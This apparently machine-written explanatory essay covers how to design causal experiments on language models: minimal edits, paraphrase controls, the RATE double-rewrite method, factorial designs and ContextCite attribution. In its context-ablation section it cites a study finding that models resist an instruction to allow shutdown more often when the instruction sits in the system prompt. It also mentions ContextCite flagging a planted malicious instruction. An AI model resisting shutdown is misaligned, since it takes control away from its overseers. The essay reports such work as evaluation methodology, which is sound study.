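In research on the internal workings of neural networks, minimality is usually a property of circuits. A circuit is a part of a network that can perform a given task by itself. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of how GPT-2 small identifies the indirect object of a sentence, calls a circuit minimal if every component in it is necessary.

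"Necessary" can mean several things. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four grades of minimality using a toy network with two binary inputs and six components. The network outputs 1 when an odd number of its components output 1, and its output always equals the second input. One component copies the second input and two others copy the first. These three form a working circuit because the two copies of the first input cancel out. Removing any one of the three breaks the circuit, so it looks minimal when components are tested one at a time. But removing both copies of the first input together leaves only the component that copies the second, which still gives the right output.

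The other meaning of minimality comes from Halpern and Pearl's definition of an actual cause, the cause of one particular event. Their minimality clause excludes unnecessary parts from a cause. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) explains that without this clause, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

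Both of these rules concern how much an explanation includes, whereas minimality of edits concerns how much an experimenter changes. A researcher could find the smallest possible circuit for answering questions about appointments and still violate minimality of edits, by using prompts that differ in tone as well as in the day.

### Why the shortest edit may not be minimal

The number of changed words is a poor guide to minimality. For example, deleting "not" from "My appointment is not on Tuesday. It's on Thursday" changes only one word, but the message then gives two different days. If the assistant asks which day is right, it is responding to the contradiction, and the evaluator learns little about how it uses the stated day.

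Sometimes a minimal edit has to change several words. If the message says "It's on Thursday the 12th, two days later than planned", an evaluator who wants to move the appointment to Friday has to change "Thursday", "12th" and "two". Changing only "Thursday" would make the message inconsistent.

Names are harder because the edit doesn't show everything a name suggests. Replacing "Chloe" with "Doris" in a medical record changes one word but probably makes the patient seem decades older. Tests for racial bias have the same problem. Many of them follow a 2004 experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés with racially suggestive names and received substantially different callback rates, as described in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026). But names that suggest a race also tend to suggest a social class. In *AgentFairBench*,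 Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) checked which race and class the names in their test suggested. The intended race was almost perfectly recoverable, and the perceived class varied with it. They therefore describe any difference they find as a response to everything a name suggests.

Minimality matters even when a test finds no difference. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026), a study of housing recommendations by AI, compared two pools of names. Of the 18 names in the first pool, 11 fell in the top quarter of a published ranking and none in the bottom quarter; the second pool had none in the top quarter and two in the bottom, so the pools differed in perceived class as well as perceived race. Swapping the names had no detectable effect, but the study could not determine whether that held for race, class or both. It proposes rebuilding the pools to match on perceived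 class and collecting new data.

Stating the attribute ("the patient is Black") avoids the class signal, but models may respond more carefully to such labels because developers train them to. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, therefore used both labels and names to vary race and sex in descriptions of patients in pain. They used two names per group so that the effect of one unusual name would not be mistaken for a group effect. In the larger of their two studies, which covered 17 models, none of 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. The agreement between labels and names makes it less likely that careful handling of labels hid a large bias, though the smaller study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in decisions to prescribe opioids.

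Evaluators can also check directly what an edit conveys. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), an audit of résumé screening, asked each model to infer the gender and ethnicity behind every name. This shows whether the edit changed the attributes it was meant to change. Evaluators would also have to ask about age, class and other attributes that should have stayed the same to find out whether the edit changed anything else.

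### The paraphrase baseline

Yang and colleagues compare a targeted edit with a paraphrase of the original prompt that changes about the same share of tokens but preserves the meaning. A language model writes the paraphrase. In one example, swapping a patient's gender changed one of 58 tokens, so the paraphrase also changed one, replacing "somewhat" with "fairly".

A paraphrase used as a control has to reword as much of the text as the edit it is compared with, because larger paraphrases change more answers. Paraphrasing 5% of the tokens flipped 6% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers about whether patients could manage their condition at home, and paraphrasing 60% flipped 14%. Comparing a light edit with a heavy paraphrase would therefore understate the edit's effect, and the reverse would overstate it.

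Flip rates also miss changes in probability that leave the model's preferred answer the same. If the probability of "yes" falls from 95% to 85%, "yes" is still the preferred answer, so the flip rate records no change. Yang and colleagues therefore also use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares the two sets of probabilities, P and Q, with their average, M:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(k) log₂[P(k)/M(k)] + ½ Σ Q(k) log₂[Q(k)/M(k)]

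The sums run over the possible answers k. The result is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if no answer has a probability above 0 in both. For the fall from 95% to 85%, it is about 0.02.

The researchers applied the baseline to several kinds of test:

| Material | Edit | Models | Larger effect than a matched paraphrase? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 919 medical exam questions | Swap gender | DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 8B | No: 14.9% of answers flipped, against 14.1% |
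| The same questions | Swap gender | DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 70B | Slightly: 7.4%, against 6.0% |
| 100 patient descriptions | Swap or remove gender | Llama 3.1, 8B and 70B | No |
| The same descriptions | Add uncertain wording | Llama 3.1, 8B and 70B | No |
| The same descriptions | Add colourful wording | Llama 3.1, 8B and 70B | Yes for 8B, on two of three questions; no for 70B |
| 4,472 short biographies | Swap gender | Qwen3, 8B and 32B | Yes, but small |
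| 70 decisions about people | Change race, gender or age | Llama 3.1, 8B and 70B | No, for any of 14 changes |

The first two rows show why testing one model isn't enough. On the exam questions, the Jensen-Shannon divergence agreed with the flip rate. For the smaller model, it was 0.101 after the gender swap and 0.096 after the paraphrase, too close to tell apart. For the larger model, it was 0.041 and 0.032, a statistically significant difference. The larger model's outputs changed less overall, and a small effect of gender was detectable beyond the effect of paraphrasing.

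The patient descriptions come from MedPerturb, a collection introduced with a report that gender and writing style influenced models' medical advice. The models answered yes or no to whether each patient should manage the condition at home, whether they should visit a clinic, and whether resources such as laboratory tests should be ordered. Four edits, three questions, two models and five measures gave 120 comparisons with the paraphrase baseline. Only five were significant after correction for multiple testing, all for colourful wording on the smaller model. Even these need some caution, because colourful wording often changed more than half the tokens, while some of the matching paraphrases changed far fewer.

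To check whether the baseline was too strict to detect anything, the researchers swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The answer flipped in 87% of cases for the smaller model and 96% for the larger one, far above the paraphrase rate. They also added one year to the patient's age, which should not affect the answer, and found almost no effect beyond the baseline.

A weaker baseline is to run the unchanged prompt repeatedly and measure how much the answers vary by chance. On the patient descriptions, the change in answers exceeded this sampling noise in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, but in 12 of those 14 it did not exceed the paraphrase baseline. The two tests use different statistics, which may account for part of the gap. But a model can also respond consistently to new wording, which rerunning the unchanged prompt cannot detect.

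The biographies give an example of a surviving effect, in a task where the models had to say whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Changing the person's gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 38%. The models were usually so confident that this shift rarely changed their answer. For the 32B model, the gender swap changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than the paraphrase did. The bias was still clear because the shift was consistently in one direction.

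That last point weakens the null result in the table's final row. Changing a 60-year-old man from white to Black raised the larger Llama model's log-odds of saying "yes" by 1.00 on average, enough to move a probability from 50% to 73%. Yang and colleagues tested whether this edit changed the model's probabilities more than a paraphrase did, and found no significant difference. But suppose a paraphrase raises the log-odds by one in half the scenarios and lowers them by one in the rest, while the change of race raises them by one every time. The effects are the same size, but only the change of race favours a group. To detect that, the evaluator has to test the direction of the effect, as the researchers did with the biographies.

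Yang and colleagues acknowledge another limitation of a null result against this baseline. Paraphrases of medical text can shift the emphasis or make a patient sound less reliable. These changes in meaning raise the baseline that the targeted edit has to exceed, so an edit that fails to exceed it may still have had an effect.

### Rewriting the rewrite

An evaluator can try to make the unwanted changes cancel out instead of comparing the sizes of two effects. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) does this for reward models, which score possible answers during the training of a language model. It estimates how much an attribute such as length or helpfulness changes the score. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, rewrites each text to add or remove the attribute, with instructions to change nothing else. It still makes other changes. For example, it nearly always corrects typos.

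The solution is to have GPT-4o rewrite its own rewrite, restoring the attribute to its original state, and to compare the two rewrites with each other. For a text y that has the attribute, the estimated effect is

R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

R is the reward model's score, Re(y, 0) is the text rewritten without the attribute, and Re(Re(y, 0), 1) is that version rewritten to have the attribute again. The formula does not include the original text's score. Both texts it does include have been through the rewriter, so neither has typos.

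To test the method, the researchers chose an attribute that should not affect the score, whether a film review starts with a vowel, and added typos only to the reviews that did. One of these reviews, with typos in 30% of its words, scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote that version to start with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points, but comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero. Across all the reviews, the single-rewrite estimate got worse as the researchers added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

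Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. The first is that the rewriter's side effects do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. A rewriter that corrects typos in both directions meets this assumption. But if it adds an example whenever it lengthens a text and cuts one whenever it shortens a text, the two rewrites will differ in examples as well as length, and the difference in examples will not cancel.

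The second assumption is that the side effects add the same amount to the score whether or not the attribute is present. If a reward model rewarded a formal style only in texts without typos, RATE would measure the effect of formality in corrected texts and overstate it for the originals.

On several leading reward models, simply comparing texts with and without an attribute gave much larger estimated effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than RATE did. Reber and colleagues suggest that reward models' well-known preference for long answers may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons.

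### Can any edit change only one thing?

One could object that minimality is impossible for text, since new words always differ from the old ones in length, frequency, tone or associations.

Part of this objection treats the new wording as an unwanted change. Philosophers have a similar dispute about mental causes. They disagree about whether, if every thought is realised in some brain state, that state must be held fixed to test whether the thought has effects. Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, replies that arguments for holding it fixed rest on mistaken assumptions about what an experimenter should control. By the same reasoning, minimality should not require an evaluator to change a message's formality while keeping every word.

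The new words may still bring other unwanted changes, but the edit does not have to be perfect as long as the control condition shares them. A placebo works this way in a drug trial, because both groups of patients then expect to recover. Suppose an edit changes the outcome by t + s, where t comes from the target and s from the unwanted changes. If the control changes the outcome by s, the difference between the two is t. This works only if the two effects are additive and the control's unwanted changes have the same effect as the edit's.

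Morla and colleagues use a control of this kind to test whether asking a model to reason step by step affects its decisions about people. The request makes the prompt longer, so they also run a version with an instruction of similar length that does not ask for reasoning. If both versions change the decisions equally, the change did not come from the request to reason.

A control accounts only for the side effects it shares with the edit under test. A paraphrase can reword as much text as a name swap, but it does not change the patient's apparent class, as the swap might. To control for class, the evaluator could swap one white-sounding name for another that suggests a different class, or use a factorial design, which varies race and class independently. The reply to the objection therefore holds only for side effects that the evaluator has thought of and matched.

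### Defining the attribute

Before choosing a control, an evaluator has to decide which changes are unwanted. For example, a name on a résumé can suggest social class as well as race, and the evaluator can't tell from the data whether to treat class as a side effect of changing the apparent race or as part of what race means to the reader. According to the encyclopedia entry, some statisticians hold that causal claims about race or gender lack a clear meaning, because nobody has said what changing them would involve. Those who share this view would instead make claims about something an experimenter can manipulate. This is fairly easy with language models, since an evaluator can always report the effect of swapping particular names or adding a particular line.

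The choice of cue can change the result. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared four ways of signalling a user's race and found that they were not interchangeable. Young and Matthews report that the study used 14.8 million prompts and that its conclusions about bias varied in size and direction with the cue.

*Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective*, a blog post by one of the researchers behind RATE, argues that researchers must define a variable before they can do causal inference, and that no formal method can define it for them. "Helpfulness" and "helpfulness without increasing the provider's legal liability" are different variables, and a rewriter will produce different texts depending on which definition it is given. The post recommends describing each attribute in plain language, using a language model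 to judge whether a text has it, and having people check a sample of the judgements. It also recommends publishing the whole labelling procedure so that others can dispute the definition and try a different one.

A reader of the post asked whether unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in data without human labels, could supply objective variables instead. The author replied that someone still has to choose how to represent the data and what kinds of patterns the algorithm can find, and that they will judge those choices by whether the results look right on familiar examples.

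The argument is persuasive about the choice of variable, but the word "subjective" can mislead, because once researchers have fixed a definition and a set of edits, anyone with access to the model can check whether those edits change its answers. Human labels also matter more than automated ones, because a language model judging the edits may overlook the same unwanted changes as the model that rewrote the texts. For a gender swap, a useful publication would include the list of replaced words, the edited prompts, people's judgements of what else had changed, and the control prompts. A critic who thought the swap had also changed the patient's apparent age could then repeat the analysis without the affected prompts.

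## Orthogonality, the rule to vary factors independently

Unlike minimality, which applies to a single edit, orthogonality applies to a set of conditions. Two factors in an experiment are orthogonal when knowing the setting of one doesn't help predict the setting of the other. Suppose an evaluator can cleanly delete either the conversation history or the saved notes, but always deletes both together. Each edit is minimal, but no analysis of the results can separate their effects.

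The remedy is a full factorial design, which includes every combination of settings. For the appointment, that means four conditions. Statisticians write +1 when a factor is present and −1 when it is absent. The accuracies here are invented:

| History | Notes | History × notes | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | 95% |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 95% |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | 95% |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | 5% |

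The products in the third column add up to zero, so the first two columns are orthogonal in the mathematical sense. An evaluator who always deletes both together has only the top and bottom rows, whose products add up to two, so the columns are no longer orthogonal.

### Main effects and interactions

A factor's main effect is the average difference it makes across the settings of the other factors. The history adds nothing when the notes are present (95 − 95 = 0) and 90 points when they are absent (95 − 5 = 90), so its main effect is 45 points. The same arithmetic gives 45 points for the notes.

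The interaction measures how much the effect of one factor depends on the other. Here it is 0 − 90 = −90 points. Some researchers report half this figure to put it on the same scale as a main effect, so readers need to check which convention a study follows.

Removing only one source at a time makes both look irrelevant, since accuracy stays at 95%. An evaluator who starts with neither source and adds one at a time will credit each with 90 points, or 180 in total, although accuracy only ever rises by 90. Comparing "both" with "neither" gives the correct total but cannot divide the credit, because very different systems produce the same two figures:

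| How the assistant works | Both | History only | Notes only | Neither | Main effects (history, notes) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either source is enough | 95 | 95 | 95 | 5 | 45, 45 | −90 |
| Each source adds its share | 95 | 50 | 50 | 5 | 45, 45 | 0 |
| It needs both sources | 95 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 45, 45 | +90 |
| Only the history matters | 95 | 95 | 5 | 5 | 90, 0 | 0 |
| Only the notes matter | 95 | 5 | 95 | 5 | 0, 90 | 0 |

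The main effects are the same in the top three rows, so they are not enough to tell those cases apart either. The difference matters in practice because a user who wants the assistant to forget the appointment has to delete both sources in the first case, but only one in the third.

Some interactions depend on the scale. Suppose accuracy is 50% with neither source, 75% with either one alone and 90% with both. In percentage points, the interaction is −10. As odds, these accuracies are 1:1, 3:1 and 9:1. Each source triples the odds whether or not the other is present, so the interaction disappears. The interaction of −90 remains on any scale, because the history has an effect only when the notes are absent.

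Interactions are also harder to measure. An interaction is a difference between two differences, so if every condition is equally noisy, its standard error is twice that of a main effect. The evaluator then needs four times as many runs to measure it as precisely.

Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, show how misleading it can be to test factors one at a time. They gave five older OpenAI models 164 programming problems and varied three things about the prompt: the output format (free, JSON or XML), the persona assigned to the model (none, developer or senior expert) and the urgency of the request (none, moderate or extreme). They ran all 27 combinations. To see whether the effects simply added up, they computed

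I = Y − (Y₀ + Δ_format + Δ_persona + Δ_urgency)

where Y is the share of problems solved under the full combination, Y₀ is the share solved with a plain prompt, and each Δ is the effect of one constraint by itself. For GPT-4o-mini with JSON, the expert persona and moderate urgency, I was −12.2 percentage points. The newer GPT-4.1 models resisted the effect.

Jadhav and colleagues call I a three-way interaction, but the textbook three-way interaction measures only how far the interaction between two factors depends on the third. Their figure also includes every interaction between two of the constraints, so the whole loss could come from a clash between JSON and the persona. Prompt length also complicates the result, as they acknowledge, because every added constraint makes the prompt longer.

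### A crossed design and an uncrossed one

Santana and Vico (2026), in *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models*, varied two properties of a message independently. They gave Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, 50 tasks that required a command-line tool, and broke the tool so that every command failed. Once the model had tried at least five times and its output had become more uncertain, the software inserted a message. The message's content was either technical (a possible permissions problem) or what the researchers call relational, which meant that it acknowledged the difficulty, assured the model that it was not at fault, and gave it permission to stop or try something else. Its register was either impersonal ("System notice") or first-person ("I can see").

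| Message | Tasks abandoned | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Technical, impersonal | 8% | 33.4 |
| Technical, first-person | 12% | 32.7 |
| Relational, impersonal | 14% | 31.0 |
| Relational, first-person | 36% | 26.7 |

Relational content has a main effect of 15 percentage points on abandonment, and first-person register has one of 13. The interaction is (36 − 14) − (12 − 8) = 18 points. If the effects of the two factors were additive, the model would have abandoned 9 of the 50 tasks (18%) in the last condition, but it abandoned 18 (36%).

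Santana and Vico conclude that the effect requires both properties. The pattern of results fits this conclusion, but the statistical support is weak. The interaction was not significant for abandonment (p = 0.107) and only just significant for the number of attempts (p = 0.046). Both main effects were significant, but they do not show that either property has an effect alone, because a factor that works only in combination with another also has a main effect, as in the third row of the earlier table.

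The design is orthogonal, but the edits are not quite minimal. The first-person relational message contains "You can stop if you want", and its impersonal counterpart contains "The option to stop is available". The researchers concede that the first gives permission more directly, which might account for some of the difference. Crossing the factors cannot fix this, because directness changes with register whenever the content is relational.

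Xu, Li and Zhang (2026), in *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers*, tested two factors separately, without testing all their combinations. Their system lets an AI agent manage its own context. A dashboard lists the size and age of each block of text in the prompt, and the agent can archive a block, replacing it with a short summary, and reread the exact text later. With Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the full system solved 38 of 75 long tasks. Without the archive it solved 27, and without the dashboard 28. Rewording the archive instructions, or laying out the same information as a status board, changed the score by no more than a point or two.

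This is good evidence that the losses came from the missing capabilities and not from incidental changes in wording. The agent's behaviour also supports this conclusion. Without the dashboard, it archived 255 times and read archived text only 57 times, while in the full system it archived 69 times and read archived text 105 times. But each variant changed only one thing about the full system, so the experiment cannot show whether wording would matter more to an agent without a dashboard.

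It also cannot show whether the archive and the dashboard depend on each other, although Xu and colleagues describe them as a coupled mechanism. Testing this would require a version with neither. The closest available comparison is ReAct, a standard agent loop without either feature, which solved 17 tasks. If ReAct is treated as that version, the dashboard adds ten tasks with the archive (38 − 28) and ten without it (27 − 17), so the interaction is zero. However, ReAct also lacks the tool for deleting blocks and the instructions on managing context, so it is not really the missing fourth condition.

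### When factors cannot vary independently

Some factors cannot be crossed even in principle. In *Downward Causation and Levels*, Woodward requires the variables in a causal claim to satisfy independent fixability, which means that interventions must be able to set them to every combination of their possible values. "Saying hello" and "saying hello loudly" fail this test because nobody can say hello loudly without saying hello, so it makes no sense to ask whether one causes the other.

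"Possible" here includes settings that don't occur in normal operation. The voltage across a nerve cell's membrane affects its ion channels, and the channels affect the voltage, so the two ordinarily change together. Hodgkin and Huxley measured how the channels responded to voltage by using a voltage clamp, a device that holds the voltage at a chosen level whatever the channels do. Similarly, an assistant's software may always write its notes from the conversation history, but an evaluator can write a note by hand or delete one. History and notes are therefore independently fixable, even if they match closely in the logs.

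The test fails when the definition of one factor includes another. Suppose an evaluator studies three factors: whether the day is in the history, whether it is in the notes, and how many of these two places contain it. The count can be 0, 1 or 2, so there would be 12 combinations if the factors were independent, but only four are possible. The evaluator cannot add the day to the notes while holding both the history and the count fixed.

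The total number of copies is a poor variable even by itself. If the assistant reads only its notes, a copy in the notes leads to the right answer but a copy in the history does not, so "the effect of having one copy" has no single value. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* discusses the same problem with total cholesterol. The effect of raising it depends on which type increases, because different types affect the heart differently.

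An evaluator with factors like these has three options, the first of which is to redefine the variables. Woodward (2015) argues in *The Problem of Variable Choice* that some choices of variables serve causal analysis better than others. Here it is better to drop the total and keep the two places. Likewise, "the message mentions the appointment" and "the message gives the appointment's day" can become one variable with three values: no appointment, an appointment without a day, and an appointment with a day.

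The evaluator can instead restrict the claim to messages that mention an appointment, and report the effect of giving the day among those messages. If neither approach answers the question, the evaluator can report a joint effect, such as the difference between a message that mentions a Thursday appointment and one that mentions no appointment, without dividing it between the mention and the day.

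Researchers' own rules for building prompts can also make factors depend on each other. *TCARD* (2026) tests 15 optional prompt components, such as a role or worked examples, but every prompt contains exactly three of them, so adding one means removing another. The results can show that worked examples help more than a role does, but not how much worked examples add to a prompt that otherwise stays the same.

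### Right angles in activation space

Researchers who study a model's activations also call two directions "orthogonal" when they are at right angles. The mathematics is the same as for the columns of a factorial design, but here it describes the activations instead of the experimenter's choice of conditions.

If two directions are at right angles, adding a vector along one does not move the activations along the other. More generally, adding a vector of length α moves the activations along another direction by α times the cosine of the angle between the two. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) compared directions derived from texts about mathematical concepts with directions for writing the concepts' names. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the cosines lay between −0.06 and +0.11, so adding a vector of length 10 along the first kind of direction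 moved the activations by at most 1.1 units along the second.

But this holds only at the layer where the evaluator makes the change, because later layers can combine the two directions. For example, one direction might hold the day from the history, an orthogonal direction might hold the day from the notes, and a later layer might use whichever signal is stronger. Removing either direction alone would leave accuracy at 95%, and removing both would lower it to 5%. The interaction would be −90, as before, even though the directions are orthogonal. In real models, *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found that intervening on either of two orthogonal directions affected the other elsewhere in the network.

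*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) proves that, under certain assumptions, concepts that are causally separate in the process that generates text get orthogonal directions in the model. But two directions can be orthogonal even though the concepts, or the model's uses of them, are causally connected.

The angle alone is also a poor guide to how much two features disturb each other. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, study sparse autoencoders, networks that split a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They define the interference between features i and j as

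I_ij = ρ_ij × π_ij × M_ij

where ρ is the cosine between their directions, π is how often they are active together, and M is the average product of their strengths when they are. Two features with a cosine of 0.5 that coincide in 1% of texts interfere less than two with a cosine of 0.1 that coincide in half of them (0.005 M against 0.05 M, if M is the same). The formula measures overlap in the reconstructed activations, not a change in the model's behaviour. Disturbance can also run one way, because an autoencoder may detect a feature along one direction and write it along another.

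Near-right angles are still useful because they help an edit to activations meet the minimality requirement. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) fine-tuned a sparse autoencoder with a penalty on overlapping features and adapted Google's Gemma 2 2B around it. While the model solved word problems, they replaced the feature for one man's name with the feature for another man's name. Over 3,960 tests, the new name appeared in the solution 74.9% of the time with the strongest penalty and 62.2% of the time with no penalty, and mathematical accuracy was about the same.

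The benefits were less consistent on other measures. With the strongest penalty, the edited solutions overlapped slightly more with the originals than without a penalty (0.773 against 0.763 on a scale from 0 to 1), but with the two weaker penalties they overlapped less. As Miller and colleagues note, the name doesn't affect the answer to a word problem. The test therefore doesn't show whether an edit stays isolated when both features affect the answer.

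A badly balanced experiment can also distort the measured angles. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) derived directions for emotions in a speech model from recordings of ten speakers. The directions for two emotions looked more alike when the same people supplied both sets of recordings than when different people did. About a third of the apparent similarity came from the shared voices.

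### Full and fractional designs

With k factors that each have two settings, a full design needs 2ᵏ conditions, so five factors require 32 and ten require 1,024. If each condition uses 50 prompts and runs each one 20 times, ten factors take just over a million runs. This is less wasteful than it sounds, because every run helps estimate every main effect, but it is often more than an evaluator can carry out.

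A fractional design runs a balanced selection of the conditions, which makes some effects impossible to tell apart. This is called aliasing, and it can hide the effects of redundant sources of information. Suppose the day of the appointment can come from the history, the notes or a later message, and the assistant is right 95% of the time if it has at least one of them and 5% of the time otherwise. If an evaluator halves the eight conditions by running only those with exactly one source or all three, accuracy is 95% in each, so none of the sources appears to matter.

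In the full design, each source has a main effect of 22.5 points, but the half design estimates it as zero. The history, for example, is present in the half design exactly when the notes and the later message are both present or both absent. Comparing conditions with and without the history therefore also compares conditions where the other two sources match with conditions where they differ. The estimate adds the main effect of the history (22.5) to the interaction between the other two sources (−22.5, under the convention that halves interactions), and the two cancel. The other half of the design, which has the conditions with no source or two sources, gives the main effect minus the interaction, which is 45 points, twice the true main effect.

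With more factors, effects can be mixed with interactions that are less likely to be large. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, tested five changes to the design and training of a small language model, using the 16 of 32 combinations with an odd number of changes switched on. Each main effect was mixed with the interaction among the other four changes, and each two-way interaction with the three-way interaction among the remaining three. This design, which statisticians call resolution V, separates main effects and two-way interactions from one another if the higher-order interactions are small.

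One of the changes was a gate on the model's attention layers. The gate lowered the loss (the model's prediction error) by 0.019 when it was the only change to the plain model, but it made no detectable difference on average across the 16 combinations. A developer who had tested it alone would have overrated it. Researchers could not tell from this design which of the other changes removed the benefit.

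Sengupta ran each of the 16 combinations twice, with different random seeds. This gave a much better estimate of the noise, but repeating the same combinations cannot separate effects that are confounded in them. An evaluator can separate those effects only by running some of the combinations that were left out.

Evaluators should decide which combinations to omit based on which interactions are plausible. A fact can easily be in several places at once, so a test for retention should include every combination of the places where it might be stored, which for three places means only eight conditions. Testing a fraction of the combinations is safer for incidental features of the prompt, such as its format or the order of its parts. But Jadhav and colleagues found losses when they combined constraints, which is a reason to choose, even for these features, a fraction that keeps two-way interactions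 separate from main effects.

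## Context ablation, or removing information from the prompt

In a context ablation, the evaluator removes or replaces information in the prompt and leaves the task and the stored memory unchanged. Anyone who can send prompts to a model can run one, and most of the difficulty is in choosing what to edit.

### Designing the edit

The evaluator first has to name the factor under test. Suppose the user writes, "My appointment has moved from Tuesday to Thursday", and later asks which day it is on. Testing whether the assistant uses the message requires a different edit from testing whether it uses the day in the message, because the message also reveals that there is an appointment. The main options are these:

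| Edit | The message becomes | Answer to expect if the assistant relies on it | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Nothing | A guess, or "I don't know" | A shorter prompt that no longer mentions an appointment |
| Neutral replacement | "My appointment has moved from Tuesday to another day" | A guess among the other days, or a question | A vaguer message than most people would write |
| Reversal | "My appointment has moved from Thursday to Tuesday" | "Tuesday" | Almost none, if the rest of the prompt fits either day |

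Deleting the message tests whether the assistant needs it. If accuracy falls, the cause could be the missing day, the missing appointment or the shorter prompt. Replacing the message with a neutral one keeps the topic and roughly the length, so a fall in accuracy suggests that the missing day is the cause.

Reversal tests whether the answer follows the stated day. It gives the strongest evidence that the assistant uses this information, because the evaluator can predict a particular new answer. A damaged prompt might make the assistant worse at answering, but it is unlikely to make it answer "Tuesday" every time. However, an assistant that repeats the last day mentioned would also pass, so the evaluator should vary the order as well ("It's on Tuesday now, not Thursday"). Reversal also can't show what the assistant would do with no information about the day.

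An evaluator who needs to delete a sentence can replace it with an irrelevant one of the same length, such as "My parking space has moved from level two to level four". This keeps the later text in the same position, which can matter a great deal. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, which covers more than 100,000 trials on 13 models, found that models were consistently less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the developer's system prompt than in the user's message.

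The evaluator then runs each version many times. If the true rates are near 50%, the difference between two batches of 30 runs has a standard error of 13 percentage points. With 200 runs per batch, the standard error falls to 5 points.

The last step is to make a similar edit to a part of the prompt that should not affect the answer, and compare the results. Suppose deleting the message about the appointment lowers accuracy from 95% to 20%, while deleting an equally long message about parking lowers it from 95% to 93%. The estimated effect of the appointment message is then 75 − 2 = 73 points. For edits that reword the text, a paraphrase of similar size serves as the control.

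### ContextCite: ranking the parts of a long prompt

Testing one sentence at a time takes a lot of computation when a prompt contains a hundred of them. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method of deleting many sentences at once, at random, and then working out which ones mattered.

The method starts with an answer the model has already given. It splits the context into d sources, usually sentences, and keeps or drops each one with probability ½. A list v records which sources remain, with vᵢ = 1 if source i is kept and 0 if it is dropped. The software then computes f(v), the probability that the model would give the original answer from the shortened context. It does this without sampling new answers, so f(v) has no noise from sampling answers.

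After repeating this, typically 32 times, the method fits a linear model to the log-odds of the original answer:

log[f(v) / (1 − f(v))] ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

The weight wᵢ is the score for source i. A weight of 2 means that keeping the source multiplies the odds of the answer by about 7.4. The fitting procedure, called LASSO, penalises the total size of the weights, which pushes most of them to exactly zero.

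In one example, Llama 3 8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. With 32 ablations, the method traced the answer to two of the sentences. Their effects on the log-odds were roughly additive, as the linear model assumes. Ordinary regression could not estimate 98 weights from 32 measurements. The penalty makes this possible if only a few sources matter, because the number of ablations needed then grows roughly with k log d, where k is the number of sources that matter and d is the total number of sources.

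Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite's rankings by deleting the highest-scoring sources and measuring how far the probability of the answer fell. Across three datasets and two models, ContextCite matched or outperformed rankings based on attention weights, gradients or similarity of meaning. When they planted a malicious instruction in a document, the instruction received the highest score more than 95% of the time.

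These scores measure what caused an answer, which can differ from what supports it. If the model gives a false answer because it misread a sentence, that sentence should get a high score even though it does not support the answer.

### When the scores mislead

Linearity fails when several sources contain the same fact, because the answer changes only if the ablation removes all of them. Suppose five sentences each give the day of the appointment. A random ablation removes all five with probability 1/32, so there is a 36% chance that none of 32 ablations removes them all. The fit would then give each sentence a weight of about zero, although together they determine the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend holding back some ablations and checking whether the linear model predicts them, but this check can miss the problem because the held-back ablations may not remove all five sentences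 either.

A low score can also occur because the model learned the fact in training, or because the answer follows from text it generated earlier. If the model generates "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the method may find no source for the second sentence, because the first sentence stays in place during the test.

Deletion can change what the remaining text means. In an example from the same work, the context is "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the second sentence, "he" refers to John, so the edit is not minimal because it adds a new fact as well as removing one.

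Later work has addressed some of these problems. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models (2026)* found that methods that score each source by its separate effect become unreliable when duplicate content is added to the prompt, and it proposed an alternative called RISE. *Tokengeist (2026)* traces answers back through earlier turns of a conversation, which helps with statements that follow from previous ones. It used 64 ablations on test conversations with a median of 77 sentences, and it reports that ContextCite, applied directly, returned only a few non-zero weights.

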